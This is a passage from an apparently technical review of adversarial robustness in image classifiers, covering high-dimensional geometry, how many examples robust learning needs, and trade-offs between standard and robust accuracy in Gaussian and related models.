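It is easy to make a robust classifier for this example by labeling everything within 0.2 of P as class 1. Every point of class 1 is then safe from changes smaller than 0.1. A point of class 2 is at risk only if it lies within 0.3 of P, and in 500 dimensions such points make up less than 10⁻²⁶⁰ of the sphere. High dimension helps the defender here, because it puts almost all of class 2 about a quarter-turn away from P.

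Proving that a robust classifier exists doesn't show how to build one, and Pal and colleagues give a method only for data that lie near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces. Their classifier represents a new input as a combination of a few training examples and takes a majority vote of those examples' labels. On MNIST, it provably withstood some changes to the input that broke randomised smoothing, a standard certified defence that takes a majority vote of a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

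Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also assume that data lie on low-dimensional surfaces. They argue that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the surface. A circle in a 500-dimensional space has codimension 499. A robust classifier must be right everywhere in a tube around the circle, and the tube extends in hundreds of directions in which the training data never vary. In an experiment with two concentric circles, ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. Nearly all the adversarial changes were within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the data.

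Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can be robust in any codimension. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and every point of the data surface is within 2(r − ε) of a training example of its own class. After a change of size ε, an input is at most ε + 2(r − ε) = 2r − ε from an example of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any point in the other class. So, except possibly at ties, the classifier is correct everywhere within ε of the data surface. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the data surface, and adding input coordinates in which the data don't vary doesn't increase it.

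Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest neighbours with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct labels only within distance r of each training example. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, this training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours, or about a thousand times as many when k is 20. The comparison is harsh because it lets the trained classifier assign any label beyond that distance. Still, real networks adversarially trained on 6,498 examples from two-dimensional sheets were less robust than nearest neighbours with 450. The advantage was less clear on MNIST, where images from an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled them but not the adversarially trained network.

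Their geometry also shows that no single boundary between the concentric spheres is most robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The boundary that is most robust to ℓ2 changes stays 0.15 from both spheres. By their formula, the boundary that is most robust to ℓ∞ changes comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, and this distance shrinks like 1/√n as the dimension n grows.

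### Do real images fill much of their space?

A sphere looks the same in every direction, so it makes no difference where an error cap lies. Real data can lack this symmetry, and then the location matters. The MNIST digits, for example, vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region at an average distance of about 6.6 from the digits by cutting along a direction of high variation. A cut along a direction of low variation gave a region that contained only 0.01% of the digits, at an average distance of just 0.084.

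Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on larger images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that a network had to sort by generator, all at several resolutions. They estimated how much space each class fills by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. The volumes were exponentially small, averaging about e^(−0.8n) for the seed classes at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.9n) at 96 × 96. They corrected the cube theorem's formula to the form given above, and with these volumes it gives a bound below zero, which guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough estimates because most of the images in each box were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a much smaller set of originals, only 300 for each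 class of seeds.

So the theorem does not apply, but its prediction was still roughly right. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 16 networks at each resolution, some of them adversarially trained, and tracked the most robust one. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the required change fell about sixfold for the food images and more than twentyfold for the generated images.

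Converting these figures to ℓ2 lengths allows a comparison with the theory. If extra pixels made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, the required perturbation length would grow in proportion to the image width, by a factor of 6.25. If the classes were evenly spread over the cube, it would hardly grow. It grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food images and from about 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated images. Real networks therefore lost much of the robustness that the enlarged digits would suggest, although their data don't satisfy the assumption that would make the loss unavoidable.

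Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause adversarial examples. An attack on trained networks can't settle this, because a better classifier might exist. Two papers give reasons to look at the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that even robust networks assign to a class a region of far higher dimension than natural images occupy.

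### Why random noise does not find the errors

High dimension also hides adversarial examples from anyone who tests with random noise, as in the 10,000-coordinate example. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved this for a single input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If we add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

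½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 photograph has dimension n = 3,072. Random noise up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change moves such a photograph across the classifier's decision boundary at most about once in ten million tries.

They then built a toy model that is accurate and stable under noise but still easy to attack. Each class is uniform over a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 0.1 apart. The balls share almost no volume, because in 10,000 dimensions almost all of each ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, perpendicular to the line between the centres. The flat boundary midway between the centres therefore misclassifies at most about 2 points in a million. A change of length 0.1 towards the other class makes it misclassify all but about 2 points in a million, while random changes of length up to 0.5 do so less than 0.4% of the time.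 No other classifier could resist the attack well, because a shift of 0.1 moves one ball exactly onto the other.

Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, though less extreme. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, about 90% of test images had an adversarial example. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and at least one succeeded for only 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, the share rose to 41%, while the formula for a flat boundary predicts about 0.02%. Either the boundaries are curved or the attack overestimated the distance to them, and an overestimate by half would explain the gap. Adding random noise during training did little to stop the attacks and substantially lowered accuracy.

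## How much more data does robust learning need?

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may have too few examples to find it. In the Gaussian model, robust learning under an ℓ∞ budget can take about √d times as many examples as standard learning. This gap disappears in a similar model with binary coordinates, and even in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels.

Before proving that robust learning can need more data than standard learning, Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of a data shortage in an experiment. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training photographs under attack, but only 47% of new ones.

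### What one example can teach

Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ to √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. They allow the noise σ to grow up to a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimension, the noise in a single coordinate can therefore be far larger than the signal.

Averaging n training inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives the weights

w = θ + (σ/√n)·z,

where z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The robust error then follows from the formula for linear classifiers, Φ(−(⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁)/(σ‖w‖₂)). In high dimension, ⟨w, θ⟩ is close to d and ‖w‖₂ is close to √(d(1 + σ²/n)).

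With one example and no adversary, the signal-to-noise ratio in this formula is about √d/σ². If σ = c·d^(1/4), the ratio is 1/c² for every d, so one example is enough for low standard error when c is small.

An adversary can subtract ε‖w‖₁ from the signal, which is never more than ε√d‖w‖₂. The ratio is then at least about

(√d/σ) · (1/√(1 + σ²/n) − ε).

The first factor is large, so the robust error is low once the second factor is clearly above zero. For small ε, this happens when n is a few times ε²σ². Because σ² can be proportional to √d, the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for ε up to 1/4. When ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

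### From one example to four

Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. After one example, each weight is 1 + 5z, where z is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign.

1. The signal ⟨w, θ⟩ is the sum of the weights, about 10,000.
2. The average squared weight is 1 + 25 = 26, so ‖w‖₂ ≈ √260,000 ≈ 510, and the noise σ‖w‖₂ is about 2,550.
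3. The standard error is Φ(−10,000/2,550) = Φ(−3.92), about 0.004%.
4. The average absolute value of 1 + 5z is 4.07, so ‖w‖₁ ≈ 40,700, and the adversary can remove 0.25 × 40,700 ≈ 10,170.
5. The robust error is Φ(−(10,000 − 10,170)/2,550) = Φ(0.07), about 53%.

The signal varies a little with the example drawn, so the robust error usually falls between 45% and 60%. A rule that always gives the same label does about as well, with a robust error of exactly 50%.

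Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so each weight becomes 1 + 2.5z. The average squared weight falls to 7.25 and the average absolute weight to 2.15. The robust error is then Φ(−(10,000 − 5,380)/1,350) = Φ(−3.43), about 0.03%.

| Weights | Signal | Removed by attack | Noise | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 example | 10,000 | 10,170 | 2,550 | 0.004% | 53% |
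| From 4 examples | 10,000 | 5,380 | 1,350 | under 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| θ itself | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

The effects of random errors in the weights mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but not under attack, because the adversary can exploit every weight, including those that are mostly noise.

### Why no learner can avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in high dimension, no method can learn from many fewer examples than averaging needs. In their proof, they draw each coordinate of θ at random from a standard normal distribution and consider how much a learner can know about θ after n examples.

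The average of label times input contains all the information about θ in the examples. The learner's best guess of θ, written m, is this average multiplied by n/(σ² + n), which shrinks it towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, a new example with label +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at m, and one with label −1 comes from an equally wide cloud centred at −m.

Suppose every coordinate of m is at most ε in size. The adversary can subtract m from each positive example and add m to each negative one. Both clouds are then centred at the origin, and the learner cannot tell them apart. Its robust error is at least 50% on average.

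A typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is about √n/σ when n is small compared with σ². The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that size, so the attack works when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). The theorem uses 8 instead of 2, which guarantees an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). With σ proportional to d^(1/4), every learner needs at least a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, so averaging is within a factor of about log d of the best possible.

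The adversary in this proof is weak. It makes the same change to every example of a class, and it needs to know only the training examples, not the classifier. Its change therefore works against any classifier learned from those examples. Researchers had already seen something similar in neural networks, where adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

The lower bound is too weak to be informative at moderate dimension. With d = 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, it comes to 0.02 examples, so it doesn't rule out a better rule that is robust after one example. If σ stays at half of d^(1/4), the most exact form of the theorem guarantees a robust error of at least a quarter after one example only once d reaches about three million.

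### Binary coordinates remove the gap

In the Bernoulli model, θ is a list of +1s and −1s. Coordinate i of an input equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. Schmidt and colleagues make τ proportional to d^(−1/4), and one training example is again enough for low standard error.

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with its class's pattern 60% of the time. A learner that uses its single training input, multiplied by the label, as its weights therefore gets about 60% of them right. On a new input, the margin has mean 400 and standard deviation 98, so the error without an attack is about 0.002%. But every weight has size 1, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can reduce the margin by 10,000ε. At ε = 0.04 the reduction is 400, and the robust error rises to about a half.

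More examples help a linear learner only to a limited extent. Even the ideal weights w = θ give a mean margin of 2,000, which a budget of 0.2 cancels. For budgets comparable to τ, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a linear learner needs at least on the order of √d/log d examples, much as in the Gaussian model. For budgets above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples it learns from.

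A nonlinear step before classification solves the problem. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. Every original coordinate is +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 can't alter its sign, and thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has equal robust and standard error for any budget below 1. Thresholding can't close the gap in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound covers every classifier.

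Most pixels in MNIST digits are almost fully black or white, so in 2018 Schmidt and colleagues tested whether thresholding would help there too. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed thresholding layer, which removes small departures from black. The network then needed far fewer training examples to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it was nearly as robust as the best networks of the time against changes of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The original network could have learned the thresholds from data, so the fixed layer probably helped because the network no longer needed examples to learn them. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values.

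### Unlabelled inputs can fill the gap

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that in the Gaussian model, a method called self-training can make a learner robust with only as many labels as standard learning needs. The rest of its examples can be unlabelled.

1. Average the labelled examples to get a first classifier.
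2. Use this classifier to guess the labels of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Average the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

Wrong guesses do little harm. Let a be the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. The final weights are aθ plus noise, and with enough inputs the noise becomes small compared with aθ. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so a can be less than 1 as long as it is clearly above zero. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the first classifier mislabels only 0.004% of inputs. It will almost certainly label four new inputs correctly, so averaging them gives the same robust error, about 0.03%, as averaging four labelled examples.

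The general theorem starts from n₀ labelled examples, enough for a standard error of at most one third. Carmon and colleagues prove that another 288ε²√(dn₀) unlabelled inputs reduce the robust error to 0.1% or less. Their guarantee for fully labelled data needs 4ε²√(dn₀) examples. The guarantee without the extra labels therefore needs 72 times as many inputs, a factor that doesn't grow with the dimension. If half of the unlabelled inputs are pure noise, the method needs about four times as many inputs in total.

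Two other papers reached similar conclusions at the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that unlabelled data can match labelled data up to a constant factor in a simple model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses a method that finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model this is the direction of θ, and a few labels are enough to determine which class lies on which side.

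In 2019, Carmon and colleagues also tried self-training on CIFAR-10. From the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, they took the 500,000 images that a classifier scored as most likely to belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used an ordinarily trained network to predict labels for these images, then trained a second network on them and the 50,000 original training images with a form of adversarial training. This network had 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The same kind of training without the extra images gave 55.4%. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. With ordinary training in the last step, accuracy under attack was 0%, so the extra data did not make the network robust without adversarial training.

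On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, adding 531,000 images to the 73,000 labelled ones raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% without using the new images' labels, and to 86.4% with them.

Extra images still seem to help more than some recent improvements in training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Their best version was 57.9% accurate under a 100-step gradient attack, although the attacks in the two papers aren't identical.

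Wang and colleagues use the Gaussian model to motivate their method. Much as in the 2019 results, they prove that a learner can close the gap with on the order of √d unlabelled inputs. Their method, however, uses only the existing training images. They make two altered copies of each image, attack both copies and blend the results. They then train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. They also use weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary.

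The theorem assumes fresh inputs, so it doesn't explain why this would work. In the Gaussian model, an altered copy of an example contains no new information about θ, and the lower bound also applies to learners that make such copies. Copies can help with photographs because researchers choose alterations that they know leave the label unchanged. The gains over plain adversarial training were modest. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 46.7% to 47.9%.

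### The exact rate in the Gaussian model

Averaging doesn't always produce the most robust classifier, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are 50 coordinates, σ = 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first coordinate of θ is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. The adversary can cancel the signal in the 49 small coordinates, so the most robust classifier ignores them and has a robust error of Φ(−1), about 16%. Averaging converges to w = θ, which still uses all 49 and has a robust error of about 20%. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) simulated this case in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. The averaging rule's error levelled off above the optimum, as the calculation predicts, while the error of their method approached it.

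Dan and colleagues' method first estimates θ and the shape of the noise. It then moves the estimate of θ as close to the origin as the budget allows and bases the weights on the result. If the noise is the same in every direction and the budget is in ℓ∞, the method moves each coordinate towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Let r be twice the length of the shrunken θ, divided by σ. They call r the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, and the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2).

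With n examples, their method's robust error exceeds this minimum by about

e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to less important factors that depend on r. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate on every problem with the same r. The proof uses the fact that a classifier's robust error is at least its standard error after the adversary has moved the class centres within the budget. Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as standard learning with the centres moved closer together.

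Comparing the rates for robust and standard learning shows roughly how much more data robust learning needs. With σ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the adversary shortens θ by ε. A robust learner then needs about e^(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2) times as many examples as a standard learner to come equally close to its own lowest possible error. If θ has length 3, the factor is about 1.3 for ε = 0.1 and about 12 for ε = 1.

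### When more data widens the gap

Adversarial training often makes a classifier worse on unaltered inputs, and more data doesn't always reduce this effect. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compare adversarial with ordinary training in the Gaussian and Bernoulli models. They limit each weight to between −W and W and use the loss −y⟨w, x⟩, which rewards large margins instead of counting mistakes. The gap is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses on unaltered test inputs.

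Suppose every coordinate of θ in the Gaussian model equals μ. If ε is larger than μ, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap widens with every additional example. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap widens at first but eventually shrinks to zero.

Their formula for the trained weights is wrong, but these conclusions still hold. Adversarial training sets each coordinate's weight w to maximise wu − ε|w|, where u is the average of label times input. If u lies between 0 and ε, the best weight is 0, because any other weight makes the expression negative. Their formula gives −W, the worst possible choice. With the correct weight, the limiting gap for ε > μ is half as large as they state. For μ = 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the gap widens until there are about 77 examples, when it is still only about 3% of the largest average margin a classifier can have.

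The mistake matters more in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), which uses the same formula to study the robust classifier's loss on its own. The paper describes three regimes. More data always lowers the loss against a weak adversary and eventually raises it against a strong one. Against an adversary of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. With the correct weight, the middle regime disappears, because more data always lowers the loss when ε < μ. The strong regime remains. When ε exceeds μ, a large sample shows that the adversary can cancel every coordinate, so training sets all the weights to zero.

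Min and colleagues found a similar effect in a model where classifiers are scored by how many mistakes they make. Points lie at whole-number positions along a line, with positive points at height μ and negative points at height −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can vary by position. To protect a positive training point, the boundary at its position must drop to μ − ε. If ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary falls below the negative point at that position, and the classifier mislabels the negative point. Training examples at new positions add more such errors.

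In both models, the proofs show that more data makes the robust classifier worse only when the budget is so large that no classifier can be robust. Simulations by Min and colleagues suggest that the harm can begin at smaller budgets. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on two-dimensional Gaussian clouds with μ = 1 and σ = 1. At a budget of 0.7, its loss on unaltered inputs kept rising as they added data. In one dimension, with a loss that counts mistakes, the error rose and then fell as they added data, for budgets between 0.7 and 1.

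## Must a robust classifier give up accuracy?

On some data distributions, any classifier that is very accurate on ordinary inputs must be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. On others, a single classifier is the most accurate on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed inputs. The outcome depends on the features of the data, the adversary's norm and the balance between the classes. A shortage of training examples can also create a trade-off where the distribution has none.

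Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into standard error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly but would mislabel after some change within the perturbation budget. Robustness and accuracy trade off when the classifier with the lowest standard error has so much boundary error that another classifier has lower robust error.

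### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the strong-and-weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has d + 1 coordinates:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent normal numbers with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, η = 3/√d, and the adversary's ℓ∞ budget ε is at least 2η but less than 1. With d = 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the smallest such budget is 0.06.

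A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, because a change smaller than 1 can't flip the sign of x₁. If a classifier only adds up the weak features, its accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1% under attack, as in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates. The Bayes classifier uses both kinds of feature but relies mostly on the weak ones. Its standard accuracy is about 99.95%, and its robust accuracy is below 1%.

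Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it. The theorem holds however the classifier was trained, so more training data can't raise the bound.

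The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the strong feature alone. The weak features of an attacked +1 example then have exactly the distribution of those of an unattacked −1 example, and the reverse. Say that the weak features "indicate" the class whose distribution they follow. Two probabilities then describe any classifier:

- u is the probability that it answers against the weak features when the strong feature agrees with them.
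- v is the probability that it answers against the weak features when the strong feature disagrees with them.

Without an attack, the weak features indicate the true label, so every answer against them is a mistake. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, which gives

standard error = pu + (1 − p)v.

After the attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label, so every answer against them is correct. The strong feature now disagrees with them whenever it is right, which has probability p. Hence

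accuracy under this attack = pv + (1 − p)u.

Now suppose the standard error is at most δ. Multiplying pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ by p/(1 − p) gives

p²u/(1 − p) + pv ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

Because p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least (1 − p)u + pv, the accuracy under attack, and the bound follows.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. These make up 5% of unattacked inputs, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases. A rule that follows the strong feature a fifth of the time, at random, and the sum of the weak features otherwise has 98.9% standard and 19% robust accuracy. The theorem allows at most 21% robust accuracy at that standard accuracy, so its bound is close to exact here.

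Researchers dispute whether the model describes images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that perturbations of images are supposed to be too small for people to notice. They argue that people are therefore both accurate and robust classifiers, so no trade-off should remain with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had answered a similar objection by noting that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. The two groups disagree about whether images contain useful information that an imperceptible change can erase. Later experiments on image features examined this question.

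### Why the norm matters

The Gaussian model shows where the trade-off comes from. Under an ℓ2 budget, the formula for linear classifiers simplifies to a robust accuracy of

Φ( (‖θ‖₂ cos α − ε)/σ ),

where α is the angle between the weights w and θ. The budget subtracts the same amount whatever the direction of w, so w = θ is best for every ε. The Bayes classifier is also the most robust linear classifier, and there is no trade-off.

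Under an ℓ∞ budget, the quantity to maximise is (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. Giving each weight the same sign as its coordinate of θ turns the numerator into the sum of |wᵢ|(|θᵢ| − ε). A coordinate with |θᵢ| below ε can only lower this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the others, the ratio is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |θᵢ| − ε. The best direction is therefore the shrunken θ of Dan and colleagues, written θ′ below, which is obtained by moving each coordinate of θ towards zero by ε, or to zero if it is closer than that. Dobriban and colleagues proved that θ′ is optimal among linear classifiers, even when one class is more common than the other.

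When the classes are equally common, Dan and colleagues' argument extends the result to all classifiers. The adversary can move the class centres to θ′ and −θ′, where the lowest possible standard error is Φ(−‖θ′‖₂/σ). The linear classifier with weights θ′ has exactly this robust error, so no classifier has a lower one. The same holds under an ℓ2 budget, where θ′ is θ shortened by ε.

To see how much the two optima can differ, suppose σ = 1, one coordinate of θ is 2 and 10,000 others are 0.03. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.06. For the Bayes weights w = θ:

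1. The signal ⟨θ, θ⟩ is 4 + 10,000 × 0.0009 = 13.
2. The noise ‖θ‖₂ is √13 ≈ 3.61, so the standard accuracy is Φ(13/3.61) = Φ(3.61), about 99.98%.
3. The sum of the weights is 2 + 300 = 302, so the adversary can remove 0.06 × 302 ≈ 18.1.
4. The robust accuracy is Φ((13 − 18.1)/3.61) = Φ(−1.42), about 8%.

Shrinking θ by 0.06 leaves 1.94 in the strong coordinate and zero in all the others, so the most robust classifier uses only one coordinate. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2), about 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.94), about 97.4%. It gives up a little over two percentage points of standard accuracy and gains almost 90 points of robust accuracy.

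Intermediate weights give intermediate results:

| Weight of each weak coordinate, if the strong one has weight 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most robust) | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| 0.0025 | 99.6% | 87.6% |
| 0.005 | 99.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.980% | 22.7% |
| 0.015 (Bayes) | 99.984% | 7.8% |

The last few hundredths of a point of standard accuracy bring by far the steepest loss of robust accuracy. Moving from the fourth row to the Bayes classifier avoids about one mistake per 20,000 ordinary inputs but lowers robust accuracy by 15 points.

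This trade-off arises only when the coordinates differ in strength. In the earlier example with 10,000 equal coordinates and a budget of 0.015, shrinking θ leaves its direction unchanged. The Bayes classifier's accuracy still drops to 93% under attack, but no other classifier does better. A large gap between standard and robust accuracy is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

The result for ℓ2 budgets requires equal noise in every direction. Suppose the 10,000 weak coordinates are replaced by their average, a single coordinate with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01. The Bayes classifier relies heavily on this small but precise coordinate, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.06 reduces its accuracy to about 8%. A classifier that ignores the average again has 97.4% accuracy under the same budget. The trade-off can therefore arise in either norm when a feature is reliable on ordinary inputs but small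 compared with the budget.

### When one class is rarer

Even with equal noise and an ℓ2 budget, a trade-off appears if one class is more common than the other. Dobriban and colleagues found the optimal robust classifier for this case. Let π be the share of +1 examples, and set σ = 1. If t is the length of an input along the direction of θ, the Bayes classifier answers +1 when t exceeds

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2‖θ‖₂).

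The optimal robust classifier uses the same direction, but ‖θ‖₂ − ε replaces ‖θ‖₂ in the formula. The adversary can in effect move the two clouds closer together, which makes the input weaker evidence about the label. The classifier should then rely more on how common each class is, so its threshold moves further toward the rarer class. When the classes are equally common, the logarithm and both thresholds are zero, so there is no trade-off.

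In one example from Dobriban and colleagues, ‖θ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% of the data is in the +1 class. The threshold is 0.69 for the Bayes classifier and 1.39 for the robust one. By their formulas, the robust classifier has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes classifier (86.3% versus 88.8%) but higher robust accuracy (81.4% versus 79.2%). Always answering −1 would score 80% on both measures, so the Bayes classifier does worse under attack than a constant answer.

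The classifier's error rate on unattacked examples from the rarer class (+1) rises from 38% to 65%, while its errors on the common class fall.

The distance between the two thresholds grows without limit as the classes become more imbalanced, but the loss of standard accuracy rises and then falls. Dobriban and colleagues describe the trade-off as growing with imbalance, which is true of the distance but not of the loss. With the same θ and ε, switching to the robust threshold lowers standard accuracy by 1.6 points when the rarer class makes up 30% of the data, 2.5 points at 20% and 1.9 points at 10%. The loss eventually shrinks because a very rare class can't add many errors to the total, even if the classifier mislabels every example of it.

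Adding a third class can make the optimal classifier change abruptly. Suppose the centres lie on a line and the classifier assigns the middle class a slab between two parallel boundaries. If the slab is narrower than 2ε, every point in it is within ε of a boundary, so an adversary can get every example of the middle class misclassified. The slab then only adds errors on the outer classes. The best classifier of this kind therefore either makes the slab wider than 2ε or never predicts the middle class, and a small change in the class proportions can switch it from one to the other. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which the middle class makes up 30% of the data and never predicting it is more robust than using the Bayes classifier. They conjecture that no classifier of any shape does better than the best slab, but they proved this only in part.

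### When a few hidden variables generate the data

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model have independent noise, which is why adding up thousands of them gives such an accurate answer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, change this assumption. They draw k hidden variables z from a Gaussian model with centres μ and −μ, and produce an input with d coordinates from them,

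x = φ(Wz),

where W is a matrix with d rows and k columns and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate. Estimates they cite put the number of hidden dimensions at about 14 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 35 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which the Bayes classifier's boundary error goes to zero as d grows, so that its robust error approaches its standard error and the trade-off vanishes. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the condition is that ε/s goes to zero, where s is the smallest singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector of hidden variables.

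The reason is easiest to see when φ leaves its input unchanged. The Bayes classifier then recovers z from x and classifies z as in the ordinary Gaussian model. A change of length ε to x moves the recovered z by at most ε/s. If each coordinate of x has noise of variance 1 and W stretches all directions equally, s is √(d/k). With 10,000 coordinates and 100 hidden variables, an ℓ2 budget of 1 can move the recovered z by at most 0.1, while the noise in z has size 1.

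Part of this gain arises because the distance between the class centres in input space grows like √(d/k) while the adversary's ℓ2 budget stays fixed, so the adversary becomes weaker relative to the data. Extra dimensions would bring no benefit if the budget grew at the same rate, as the size of an equivalent perturbation does when we enlarge an image of a digit by copying its pixels.

An ℓ∞ budget is a harder test because it allows a change of length up to ε√d. The shift in z is then at most ε√k. With ε = 0.06 and 10,000 coordinates, this bound is 0.6 for 100 hidden variables and 6 for 10,000. The number of hidden variables limits the damage, but the theorem doesn't imply that the damage disappears as d grows with k and ε fixed.

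Low-dimensional structure also doesn't protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that the boundary error of a rule that uses only the first coordinate stays above a fixed positive constant for all k and d. But a learner can avoid this without knowing W. They prove that when φ is the identity, a linear classifier adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget has vanishing boundary error under the same condition on W.

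In 2022 researchers used artificial digits to test how the number of hidden dimensions in the data affects a classifier's robustness. They fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to the zeros and sixes in MNIST, generated new images from these mixtures and attacked the Bayes classifier, which they could compute exactly. Its boundary error shrank towards zero as they reduced the number of hidden dimensions. But they designed the attacks against a separate neural network, so attacks aimed at the Bayes classifier itself might have found more errors.

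Javanmard and Mehrabi also cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who assume instead that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so some classifier makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in several image datasets were further apart than the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. This suggests that robust networks lose accuracy on those datasets for some other reason.

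### When the learner has too few examples

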